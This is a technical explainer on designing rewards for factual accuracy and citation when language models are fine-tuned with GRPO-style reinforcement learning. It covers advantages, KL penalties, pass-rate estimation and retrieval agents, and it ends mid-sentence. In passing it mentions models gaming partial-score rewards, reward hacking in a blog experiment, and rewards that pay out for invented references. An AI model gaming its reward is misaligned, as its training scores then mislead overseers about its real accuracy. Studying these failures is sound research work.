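# Reward design for factual accuracy and citation in fine-tuned language models

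## What is trained and what the reward sees

Large language models write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. Fine-tuning trains such a model further, for a narrower purpose, after it has learned from a large body of text. In reinforcement learning, one way of fine-tuning, the model writes answers and a grader (a program or a second model) gives each one a number, the reward. The training algorithm then makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Reward design means deciding what the number should measure. This is easy for arithmetic but difficult for factual accuracy and citation, because the reward has to go up when statements are true and the references exist and support them, and most ways of checking this are partial or expensive.

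Citations in AI answers to medical questions still have much room for improvement. Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, turned 70 recommendations from orthopaedic guidelines into questions, and five graders each asked ChatGPT-5 all 70 with web search available. The 350 answers contained 2,736 references. The study classed about 7% of these as fabricated, a count that includes studies missing from PubMed, the index of biomedical literature. Another 49% matched PubMed in every field, from title to page numbers. Only 28 answers (8%) had an error-free reference list.

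For example, a question might ask how soon after admission surgeons should operate on an older adult with a broken hip, and request references. In one of the simplest possible rewards, the grader compares the model's answer with the reference answer, "within two days", and gives a score of one if they agree and zero otherwise.

### One training step

The model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over every possible answer to the hip question. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that most work on this subject now uses. In each training step, the policy generates several complete answers to the same question, with enough randomness that they differ. Each complete answer, including any searches the model makes along the way, is a rollout, and the G rollouts for one question form a group. The grader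 scores each rollout. The algorithm converts the scores into advantages, which measure how far each rollout's score is above or below the group average. It then adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of above-average rollouts more probable and those of below-average rollouts less probable, and the next step uses the updated policy to generate new answers.

The number of rollouts sampled per prompt varies. *ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used eight per passage to train a small model to find the paper that a scientific passage cites. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) trained its R1-Zero model for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total. The *DeepSeekMath* runs used 64 per question.

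The advantage of rollout i, with reward rᵢ, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If the policy answers the hip question eight times and gets it right once, the rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of √(0.125 × 0.875), about 0.331. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331, about 2.65, and each wrong answer gets −0.125 / 0.331, about −0.38. The eight advantages sum to zero. (Code that computes the standard deviation with G − 1 in the denominator gives 2.47 and −0.35.) For binary rewards, *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general case as √(n⁻/n⁺) for a success and −√(n⁺/n⁻) for a failure, where n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of right and wrong rollouts. A success therefore gets a larger advantage when successes are rarer in the group. With four right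 out of eight, each success gets only 1.

If all eight answers are wrong, the mean and standard deviation are both zero, and so is every numerator. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator so that the quotient is zero instead of undefined. The policy learns nothing from these eight rollouts, although all of them had to be generated and graded. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) point out in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* that the same happens when all eight answers are right. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, discards such groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which uses DAPO, keeps a group only if it has at least one correct and one incorrect rollout. Filtering keeps these groups out of the batch, but it doesn't produce a correct answer when all the rollouts are wrong. How often all the answers in a group get the same reward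 depends on the pass rate and on G.

Mishra and colleagues prove that when the reward depends only on the final output, every token in a rollout receives the same credit. If the one answer with "within two days" supports it with an invented trial, the tokens of the invented title get the same +2.65 advantage as the correct advice. If one of the seven failed answers cites a real, well-chosen paper, training makes that citation less likely along with the rest of the answer.

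GRPO also rewards lucky guesses. On a question with four options, blind guessing gets four of 16 rollouts right on average, and these receive the same credit as rollouts that reasoned to the answer. Wang and colleagues propose giving every success the same weight, however rare it is. On a half-billion-parameter model, their version averaged 36.6 over eight mathematics benchmarks, against 34.2 for GRPO and 36.3 for DAPO, but it scored three points lower than GRPO on one of them, MATH-500. These results are weak evidence for changing the formula. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another modification, Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by the standard deviation. The hip example would then give 0.875 and −0.125.

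### The KL penalty

A policy that chases reward alone can drift a long way from the model it started as, and lose abilities that the reward never measured. The usual remedy is a penalty on drift. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, state the objective in its common form:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})]$$

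Training maximizes the average reward, over prompts x from the training set and answers y that the policy writes, minus β times the distance between the policy and a fixed reference model, usually the starting model. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which takes the logarithm of each output's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and averages this over the policy's outputs. It is zero when the two models agree. GRPO puts this term in the loss rather than the reward, so it doesn't affect the advantages. If all eight answers in a group fail and get the same reward, their advantages are zero and only this term changes the policy.

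The objective has a known exact solution, which helps to see what the penalty protects. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With a reward of one or zero, training raises the probability of every rewarded answer by the same factor relative to every unrewarded one. The rewarded answers keep their proportions among themselves, so a detailed correct answer does not become less likely relative to a terse correct one. Detailed answers as a group can still become less common if they usually contain some error and terse ones usually don't, because terse answers then held most of the rewarded probability before training.

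Chen and colleagues gave a reward of one only when a checker found nothing anywhere in the response that contradicted retrieved documents. In an ablation with β at 0.001, the model got the reward by writing short, uninformative responses, and raising β to 0.003 stopped this. But their main runs used 0.001 for the larger of their two models, so the setting does not seem to carry over from one model to another. The range is wider across other papers. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04, and *Reasoning Curriculum* dropped the KL penalty to encourage exploration. *DeepSeek-R1* kept β at 0.001 but replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, which limits how fast the policy drifts more than how far.

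### Showing the answer, or showing which is better

Reinforcement learning needs a grader but no example reply. In supervised fine-tuning, someone supplies a good reply to the hip question, including references, and training raises the probability of each of its tokens. Preference tuning needs two replies and a label for the better one. Its best-known form, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other.

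*DeepSeekMath* puts all of these methods into one formula, in which each update is a weight times the direction that makes an output more probable. In supervised fine-tuning, the weight is always one and the outputs come from a dataset. In GRPO, the weight is the advantage and the outputs come from the current policy. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore teach the model an answer it would never have written, while GRPO can only strengthen outputs the policy samples. This seems to favor supervision when right answers are rare, although Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuning a model on knowledge it does not already hold can make it hallucinate more.

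They also compared the methods on Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model. Before training, 61.9% of the claims in its long answers were wrong, averaged over two benchmarks. For the supervised baseline, they sampled eight responses per prompt, scored each by the share of its claims that documents supported, and trained on the best one, which lowered the rate to 60.9%. DPO on pairs with a large gap in the same score lowered it to 53.4%. Reinforcement learning with that score as the reward reached 40.6%, and with their own all-or-nothing reward 37.5%. The largest drop, about 13 points, came from switching from DPO to reinforcement learning with the same score, while changing the reward lowered the rate by about three more. A plausible reason for the larger drop is that reinforcement learning keeps grading the current model's mistakes, whereas the supervised and DPO data came from the starting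 model and stayed fixed. *DeepSeekMath* reports a similar pattern for a model trained on its own correct solutions. Sampling from the current model instead of the starting one made little difference early in training but a clear difference later.

### What a grader can check

"Factual and well cited" covers at least five properties, and an answer can have some without the others.

| Check | What the grader needs | How a reply to the hip question could pass and still be bad |
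|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | A reference answer | "Within two days", followed by an invented trial |
| Each claim is true | Evidence on every statement | True remarks about hips that never address timing |
| The cited source exists | An index or a working link | A real paper about knees |
| The source supports the claim | The text of the source | A real paper that makes the claim, about young athletes |
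| The source is relevant | A judgement of topic or fit | A real trial of surgical timing that found the opposite |

A model can answer correctly and still give bad references. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 beat the average score of senior residents on an orthopaedic examination, but a third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented, under correct answers as well as incorrect ones. So a reward for the answer alone probably can't be relied on to fix the references. Whether a reference exists is also a separate question from whether it is relevant. *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management* examines one output with 45 references, of which 30 were relevant in content, but only 11 agreed fully with PubMed and 15 could not be matched to a PubMed article.

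Checking that a cited source exists takes less work than any other citation check. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten systems. They found that 3–13% did not work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so those links had likely never existed. Medicine was among the worse fields. When the researchers gave three models a tool for testing their own links, dead links fell below 1%.

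Citing a page that supports the claim is much harder than citing a working link to a page on the right topic. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) graded citations from 14 models on whether the link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the specific claim. GPT-5.4 scored 100%, 94% and 48% respectively. The best model on support, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 77%. A language model judged the citations, and people reviewed 50–100 of its verdicts. The judge marked claims as unsupported when it was uncertain, so the support scores may be somewhat too low. Even so, these models have little left to gain from a reward for working links and on-topic pages. Bernstein and colleagues did not check support, so they call their 49% an upper bound on how reliable the references are.

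A reward for relevant sources needs a definition of "relevant." Onweller and colleagues count a source as relevant if it shares a topic with the claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, sets a stricter test by requiring the source to be adequate for the particular user and decision, given its study design, its date and the population it covers. If the claim is about hip surgery, a twenty-year-old case series on the procedure would pass the first test but fail the second.

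Rewards in use cover different parts of the table. *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on training research agents, separately scores whether citation labels point to a real retrieved snippet and whether the snippets support each claim. Choi and colleagues give a reward of 1 if the model selects the same paper that the original author cited. Their model can only select papers that its search has returned, so the selected paper always exists. The reward does not check whether that paper supports the passage, and a different paper that supports it equally well gets 0. The researchers call the author's choice a proxy, which seems fair.

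### Binary is not the same as sparse

A binary reward has two possible values. A sparse reward is one that the current policy rarely earns. People often confuse the two because the textbook example, a reward of one for a correct answer to a very hard question and zero otherwise, is both. You can tell from the grader's code whether a reward is binary. Sparsity depends on the question and how good the policy is at the time, so the same reward can be sparse in the first week of training and frequent in the third.

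The reward in *ATTRICITE* is binary but not sparse, because the untrained model already found the right paper 49% of the time on the test set, so a typical group of eight would contain both successes and failures. Training on 350 passages raised accuracy to 60%. For short questions, Chen and colleagues use a binary reward that also gives a reward of 1 for "I don't know", so a model that can say so when it doesn't know can earn the reward even when it has no chance of answering correctly.

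A graded reward can also be sparse. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026), on clinical questions, uses a reward based on the overlap between the medical concepts in the model's answer and those in the reference. Early in training, incoherent answers yielded no recognizable concepts, so the overlap was empty and this part of the reward gave no gradient.

Much of the argument over binary rewards depends on the difference between how sparse a reward is and which values it can take. The objection that binary rewards teach too little is about sparsity, which an easier question or a better starting model can address without changing the reward. Chen and colleagues favor binary rewards and argue that partial scores encourage a model to game them. Their argument is about the reward's values, so it would hold at any pass rate.

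Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, only their pattern matters, not their size. Seven answers at 0.50 and one at 0.51 produce the same advantages as seven failures and one success, which are 2.65 for the highest-scoring answer and −0.38 for each of the others. If the extra hundredth reflects a slightly better answer, the graded reward captures a difference that a binary one would have missed, but if it is noise in the grader, it pushes the policy in a random direction as strongly as a real success would.

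## Estimating how often a binary reward will give a signal

The hip question has one right answer and an enormous number of wrong ones, so a reward for the right answer alone can look hopeless. But the policy doesn't choose evenly among all possible answers. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ five-token answers, and a policy that puts 30% of its probability on the right one still writes it about three times in ten. The number of wrong answers matters only through the pass rate on a prompt x,

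$$p(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

which adds up the probability of every answer y that earns the reward. "Within 48 hours" adds to p just as "within two days" does, if the grader accepts both.

For well-cited answers, p is often small because the reward requires several parts of the answer to be right at once. If an answer has n independent parts, each right with probability s, then p = sⁿ. At the 48% support rate that Onweller and colleagues found for GPT-5.4, an answer with four citations would pass an all-or-nothing check about 5% of the time, and one with ten less than 0.1% of the time.

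Real answers are error-free more often than this multiplication predicts. In the orthopaedic test by Bernstein and colleagues, answers had about eight references each. If each reference had matched PubMed independently at the overall rate of 49%, about 0.3% of the answers would have had an error-free list, but 8% did. Errors probably cluster in some answers, and short lists are easier to get right than long ones, so a designer who wants to know p should measure it.

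### The chance of a mixed group

GRPO learns from a group only if the group is mixed, with at least one success and at least one failure. The rollouts for a prompt are independent draws from the same policy, so all G of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G and all succeed with probability p^G. What remains is the chance of a mixed group:

$$P_{\text{mixed}} = 1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

The formula gives these values:

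| Pass rate p | Mixed, G = 8 | Mixed, G = 16 | Mixed, G = 64 | Rollouts per mixed group, G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 0.832 | 0.972 | 1.000 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.570 | 0.815 | 0.999 | 14 |
| 0.05 | 0.337 | 0.560 | 0.962 | 24 |
| 0.01 | 0.077 | 0.149 | 0.474 | 104 |
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.062 | 1,004 |

The formula is symmetric, so a prompt the policy gets right 95% of the time is as unlikely to give a signal as one it gets right 5% of the time. *DRIFT* (2026) uses the formula to define medium difficulty, requiring at least 80% of groups to be mixed. With eight rollouts, pass rates from 0.2 to 0.8 meet this threshold.

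Larger groups help less than the table first suggests. When p is small, the chance of a mixed group is close to G × p, so doubling the group size doubles both that chance and the number of rollouts. The policy therefore has to generate about 1/p rollouts for each mixed group, whatever G is. At a pass rate of 0.001, that means 1,004 rollouts in groups of eight and 1,032 in groups of 64. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, when they trained models to recover from a corrupted line of reasoning. At the start, the models almost never recovered. Li and colleagues note that a larger group is more likely to contain a recovery, but takes more compute and leaves recoveries as rare as before.

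The average variance of the rewards is easy to log during training, but it can hide how many groups give no signal. *Where Groups Split* (2026) works through the case of p = 0.05 and G = 8, in which 66% of groups have exactly zero variance. The other groups bring the average sum of squared deviations from the group mean to 0.33 across all groups, which looks like a modest but steady signal.

The algorithm determines whether the variance or the share of mixed groups is more useful to track. *R1-Code-Interpreter* (2025) proves that the expected squared size of the policy gradient is at most proportional to p(1 − p)(1 − 1/G), which is largest at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0 and p = 1. This result applies when advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO. When they are, the advantages in every mixed group have a mean square of exactly one, so the share of mixed groups is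 the better guide to how much the policy will move.

The formula also assumes that the grader makes no mistakes. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) considers a group of eight correct rollouts and a grader that has a small probability of wrongly failing each one. If that probability is 2%, 15% of such groups get mixed rewards, and if it is 10%, 57% do. When the grader fails one of the eight, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.47 and the rest get +0.35, although all eight are correct.

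On hard prompts, accepting wrong answers does more damage than rejecting right ones. Suppose the policy answers correctly once in 1,000 tries and the grader accepts all right answers and 1% of wrong ones. In 100,000 rollouts, 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones will pass, so about ten of every eleven rewards go to wrong answers. The measured pass rate would be 1.1%, about eleven times the true one. This matters for citations because graders often have to judge whether a source supports a claim, and they make mistakes.

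A pass rate measured before training also goes out of date. *SEVA* (2026) describes an agent that checks whether evidence supports a claim. At the start of reinforcement learning, 37% of its rollouts had both the right label and a valid format. After 350 GRPO steps, the standard deviation of rewards within a group had fallen to about 0.05, and the paper describes the gradient as effectively zero. In a group of eight binary rewards, the standard deviation is 0.35 when one reward differs from the other seven. If 0.05 is an average over such groups, at most about one in seven still contained both rewards.

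### How much one verdict tells the policy

A mixed group gives the policy something to learn from, but a single pass or fail carries little information. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is what you learn from the result of a fair coin toss. A verdict on a rollout with pass rate p carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, a quantity called the binary entropy. It reaches its maximum of one bit at p = 0.5, and it falls towards zero as the verdict becomes predictable. Supervised fine-tuning shows the policy the right answer instead. If there are N equally likely answers and one is correct, seeing it gives log₂ N bits.

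| Equally likely answers N | Chance of guessing right | Bits from one verdict | Bits from seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.286 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.081 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 10.0 |

Most of the difference comes from failures. With 1,000 equally likely answers, a wrong guess rules out one and leaves 999, which gives log₂(1000/999), or about 0.0014 bits. A right guess gives the full ten bits but happens once in 1,000 tries. Weighting both outcomes by their probabilities gives the 0.011 bits in the table. A learner that never repeated a guess would need about 500 guesses on average, while one that samples at random, as a policy does, would need 1,000.

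Rejecting a wrong answer helps more when the policy is confidently wrong. Suppose it answers "within a week" 60% of the time and the correct "within two days" 1% of the time. If training removed "within a week" entirely and the other answers kept their relative proportions, the correct one would rise to 2.5%. That is a useful gain, although the rejection wouldn't show which of the remaining answers is right. GRPO would rarely achieve even this gain on these prompts, because a group in which every answer fails gives it no reward signal.

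### Signal and noise in the gradient

The number of bits sets an upper limit on what training could learn, but a more practical measure is how many rollouts it takes to find out which way to move the weights. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on the number of rollouts in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. They pick any direction in the space of the model's weights and ask whether the reward rises or falls along it. Each rollout contributes a number Z, the reward times the rate at which the rollout's log-probability changes in that direction. The average of Z is the slope they want to estimate.

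If a rollout fails, its reward is zero and so is Z. The mean of Z is therefore p times its mean among successes, and the mean of Z² is p times its mean among successes. Song and colleagues define the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of a rollout as the size of the mean divided by the root mean square:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \sqrt{p}\;\cdot\;\frac{|\,\mathbb{E}[Z \mid \text{pass}]\,|}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[Z^2 \mid \text{pass}]}} \;\le\; \sqrt{p}$$

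The fraction cannot exceed one, because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. At a pass rate of 0.001, the ratio is at most 0.03.

Song and colleagues conclude that finding the sign of the slope with probability 1 − δ takes on the order of (1/p) log(1/δ) rollouts. Their proof uses a concentration inequality, which shows only that roughly this many rollouts are enough when the SNR is close to its bound. A simpler argument shows that roughly this many are also necessary. If every rollout fails, the estimated slope is zero and has no sign. The probability that all N rollouts fail is (1 − p)^N, and keeping it below 5% takes about 3/p rollouts, or 3,000 at a pass rate of 0.001.

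The lemma rests on two simplifying assumptions. First, all rollouts come from the starting policy, so the lemma describes only the beginning of training. Second, the algorithm has no baseline, whereas GRPO subtracts the group mean. The second assumption probably matters little when successes are rare, because subtracting a baseline of about p gives each failure a weight of about −p, which at p = 0.001 is about a thousandth the size of a success's weight.

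*RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training agents, gives a bound for the case with a baseline. The SNR of a gradient estimated from G rollouts is at most √G times the standard deviation of the reward, divided by the noise in the reward. For a binary reward with a small pass rate p, the numerator is close to √(Gp), so a pass rate 100 times lower requires 100 times as many rollouts to keep the numerator the same. The bound does not limit the SNR when the grader is noiseless, because the denominator is then zero.

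The SNR falls much faster when a requirement has many parts. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) analyses a reward given only if n independent parts all succeed, each with probability p. The SNR shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2), the square root of the overall pass rate pⁿ, as expected from the lemma. If each part succeeds half the time, going from two parts to ten cuts the SNR by a factor of about 16.

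### The base model barrier

Successes might be rare at first and become common during training, so a bound on the first steps doesn't determine what a whole run can achieve. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies the whole run in a simplified model. The policy generates N tokens from a vocabulary of size k, and training changes only a final linear layer on top of fixed features. Each prompt has exactly one correct response, and only that sequence earns the reward. The paper also assumes a margin γ, meaning that some setting of the weights scores each correct next token at least γ above every alternative, as long as the tokens before it are correct.

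The result for prompts within the model's reach is encouraging. If the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) gives the correct response a probability of at least α, a version of policy gradient can raise that probability to 1 − ε. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of times it must query the grader is about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

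The number of queries therefore grows with 1/α, the same dependence on the starting pass rate as in the lemma by Song and colleagues. But if the base model does no better than random typing, α is k^(−N), and the number of queries grows exponentially with the response length N.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the likelihood quantile to cover a whole set of prompts. They rank the prompts by the probability that the base model assigns to the correct response, and take the value below which a share ε of the prompts falls. A designer who wants an average error of 5% can ignore the hardest 5% of prompts, so the relevant pass rate is the one just above that cutoff. In the worst case, the number of queries must scale with one over this quantile, and no other algorithm that uses only outcome rewards can do substantially better.

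The barrier comes from combining this with a limit on pre-training. In the worst case, a base model's likelihood quantile at a given ε exceeds that of random typing only if the model has seen enough examples for ordinary supervised training to have already reduced its average error to about ε. Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards then can't reduce the average error much below what the base model could reach without exponentially more training. Checking each token as the policy writes it avoids this exponential growth, because the policy can find the right sequence one token at a time. With 32 possible tokens and 128 positions, the worst-case amount of training scales with 32 × 128 = 4,096 instead of 32¹²⁸, about 10¹⁹³.

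In one small test, the inputs fell into 32 clusters, and for four of them the base model gave the correct response a probability below 10⁻¹². Training with outcome rewards for 4,000 steps of 1,024 samples each, about four million samples in total, improved none of the four. Training with token-level rewards raised their average.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also tested two real models, Qwen3-8B-Base and its post-trained version Qwen3-8B, with 64 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. Both versions scored zero on the hardest problems, which they take as a sign that post-training did not extend the range of problems the model can solve. But 64 failures in a row are compatible with a pass rate of 3 or 4%. The experiment cannot distinguish an impossible problem from a hard one, so the evidence for the barrier in real language models is weak.

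The theorems are also worst-case results, which prove that some sets of prompts behave this badly. In practice, training on easier prompts may raise the pass rate on harder ones. This seems likely for mathematics, where the same methods solve many problems, but less likely for isolated facts, since learning the date of one trial doesn't help a model recall the date of another.

### A memorization test

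The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes an informal experiment in which small neural networks had to memorize one random number between 1 and N. One version received the number itself. Another guessed and received only a right-or-wrong signal, and a third received a reward that depended on how close each guess was.

| N | Episodes, number shown | Episodes, right or wrong | Episodes, distance reward |
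|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 19 | 7,004 |
| 100 | 2 | 129 | No convergence in 10,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 599 | No convergence in 10,000 |

Random guessing takes N tries on average, and the network took more than N every time, so the counts don't support the post's suggestion that the network did slightly better than random search. The post bases this on a power law fitted to the middle column, with an exponent of 0.89. The exponent is below one because the overhead was proportionally largest at N = 10.

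The experiment confirms the arithmetic for a learner that knows nothing at the start, but provides little evidence about language models. The post reports 60 runs, although three methods, three sizes and ten random seeds would make 90. In a version with a one-billion-parameter language model, only three of 120 runs converged, which the post attributes to poor settings. The post attributes the distance reward's failure to reward hacking, but gives no evidence to rule out poor settings there too.

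### Whether the shortage of bits matters

Compared with pre-training, a binary reward looks far worse per token than per answer. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In pre-training, the model predicts each next token in a large body of text and then finds out what it was. Ord estimates that this provides at most 16 bits of information per token early on and about 3 bits for most of the run. Reinforcement learning with a binary reward provides at most one bit per rollout. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for a 10,000-token rollout, and at most a millionth of a bit per token for an agent that writes a million tokens per task.

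The gap is narrower for short factual answers. A 200-token reply with a pass rate of 0.5 gives 0.005 bits per token, which is 600 times less than pre-training rather than 30,000. If the model searches and reads for thousands of tokens before answering, the gap widens again to Ord's figures.

Low pass rates further reduce the information a binary reward provides. A pass/fail verdict carries more information than seeing the correct answer only when the pass rate p is above 0.5. A policy that starts at p = 0.001 has to pass through 0.01 and 0.1 before it reaches 0.5. If each tenfold improvement takes about as much compute as the last, the policy spends most of its training at pass rates where verdicts carry the least information.

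Defenders of reinforcement learning usually argue that the few bits it provides are all about the task. Next-token prediction teaches a model about spelling, style and everything else in the text, and very little of that affects whether it gives the right surgical advice. That difference would explain how a model that already has the relevant knowledge can improve quickly. Choi and colleagues improved their citation model by 11 points with a training set that yields at most 2,800 bits per pass, one for each of eight rollouts on 350 passages.

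Ord anticipates much of this. He says his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are more useful than others, because success at a task is nearly always relevant to it, while the wording of a hasty online comment is not. He guesses that scarce information limits a model's breadth, so reinforcement learning can make it very good at what it trains on with little benefit elsewhere.

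The two positions mostly rely on different measures. Ord uses information of any kind per unit of compute, while the defence is based on progress on one task per training step. Pre-training can therefore provide more information for the same compute even if reinforcement learning makes more progress on the task with each step. Reinforcement learning still needs a reasonable pass rate, because learning is slow when a bit arrives only once in 1,000 rollouts, however relevant that bit is.

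Sources disagree on whether bits per token predict how fast a model learns a task. One piece of evidence that they don't is that reinforcement learning often beats supervised training on a model's own best answers, even though the supervised version learns from every token. Chen and colleagues found a gap of about 20 points when both methods used the same score. This doesn't refute Ord's arithmetic, because the model's own text contains no new information about the world. The only outside information is the grader's choice of which answers to keep, so the supervised version gets as few bits per answer as reinforcement learning does.

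The defence also assumes that the reward measures the task. When the aim is accurate citation, some of the signal from an answer-only reward trains the model in the wrong direction, because the reward accepts correct answers even when their references are invented.

### Running a pilot

All of these results depend on p, which a designer can estimate with a pilot before training. The designer samples training prompts at random, has the starting policy answer each one many times, and grades the answers. The sampling temperature, length limit, search tools and grader should match those used in training, since each can change the pass rate. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's 64 answers per prompt are a reasonable start. With 200 prompts, this is 12,800 rollouts, as many as DeepSeek used in 25 training steps for R1-Zero.

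The next step is to plot the pass rate for each prompt, because the average can be misleading. In *SEVA*, the average pass rate was 37% at the start of training. If every prompt had that pass rate, 97% of groups of eight would contain both successes and failures. If the model always succeeded on 37% of the prompts and never on the rest, no group would contain both.

For a prompt with k successes in n rollouts, the share of mixed groups to expect is

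$$\hat P_{\text{mixed}} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-k}{G} + \binom{k}{G}}{\binom{n}{G}}$$

This is the probability that G rollouts drawn at random from the n include both a success and a failure. If one rollout in 64 succeeds, the probability is 0.125 for groups of eight. Averaging this probability over the prompts estimates the fraction of the training batch that will give a signal.

Even when a prompt has no successes in n trials, we can put an upper limit on its true pass rate, p. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n, so the 95% upper confidence limit is about 3/n. This approximation is rough for small n. After eight failures it gives 0.375, but the exact limit is 0.31.

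| Failures in a row | Pass rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.046 |
| 300 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 0.001 |

A prompt may still be worth training on even if the model fails all 64 attempts at it. If the prompt's true pass rate were at the upper limit of 0.046, 31% of its groups would be mixed. More than half of prompts with a true pass rate of 1% will show no success in 64 attempts.

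It is therefore worth sampling the zero-success prompts again before discarding them. If 100 of them get 64 new rollouts each and all 6,400 fail, their average pass rate is below about 0.0005. This calculation should use only the new rollouts, because the prompts were chosen for failing all the old ones. The limit applies to the average, so a few prompts could still have a higher pass rate.

Before relying on the plot, someone should read a sample of the successes, especially on hard prompts, where most successes can be wrong answers even if only a small share of wrong answers pass. The failures are worth reading too, because some may be formatting problems, which are much easier to fix than missing knowledge. *SEVA*, for example, counted answers with an invalid format as failures in its 37% figure. If most prompts fall between 0.2 and 0.8, a binary reward will give a signal in most groups.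 If most are near zero because the policy can't produce the answer, the designer will need hints, easier prompts or a different reward. Repeating the pilot on a saved copy of the policy every few hundred steps will show whether the prompts have become too easy.

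## Answering from memory or from retrieved sources

If the pilot shows pass rates near zero, letting the policy look things up may help more than any change to the reward. A policy that answers from memory (closed-book) has to write out a reference's authors, title, journal and year, and can get any of them wrong, whereas a policy with search results only has to choose a reference from them.

Suppose that the policy, working from memory, gives the right reference for the hip question once in 10,000 tries. Then 0.08% of groups of eight rollouts are mixed, so getting one mixed group takes about 10,000 rollouts. If the policy is instead given 20 records that include the right one, even picking at random succeeds 5% of the time, and 34% of groups are mixed.

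This assumes that the search has already found the target. In general, the pass rate is a product:

$$p = P(\text{target retrieved}) \times P(\text{target selected} \mid \text{target retrieved})$$

If the search finds the target 60% of the time, a random pick passes 3% of the time. The share of mixed groups also depends on whether the rollouts search independently or get the same results. If each rollout writes its own query and succeeds independently, 22% of groups are mixed. If all eight rollouts get the same results, the share is 60% of 34%, or 20%.

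That difference is small because a random pick usually fails, but it grows as the policy gets better at choosing. In *ATTRICITE*, the untrained model's searches found the right paper 58.6% of the time, and when they did, the model selected that paper 84.2% of the time. At those rates, 99% of groups of eight would be mixed if the searches were independent, compared with 44% if the passage alone determined whether the search succeeded. The true figure is probably in between, so a pilot should record search success for each prompt.

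Giving a model retrieved sources doesn't guarantee that the reward will provide a learning signal. In *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave a model up to 60 retrieved notes from past conversations and rewarded only answers that exactly matched the reference. Training with four rollouts per group provided no learning signal because the model almost never produced the exact wording.

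### Training a search agent

The policy can also learn to do the searching. An early example is *Search-R1*, by Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), which uses only an outcome reward. One rollout and its update go as follows:

1. The prompt tells the policy to reason first, and to write a search query between two markers if it lacks some knowledge.
2. When the policy closes a query, the software pauses it, runs the search on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and adds the top three passages to the text.
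3. The policy continues with the passages in view and can search again. If it writes neither a query nor an answer, the software adds a line asking it to rethink.
4. The rollout ends when the policy answers or runs out of actions.
5. The grader gives 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. It ignores the queries and the passages.
6. The algorithm computes advantages and updates the weights, using only the tokens that the policy wrote.

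The last step leaves out the retrieved text because the policy didn't choose it. The probability of a rollout is a product over its tokens. The policy's weights determine the probabilities of the tokens it writes, but they have no effect on what the search engine returns for a given query. The retrieved tokens therefore drop out when we differentiate:

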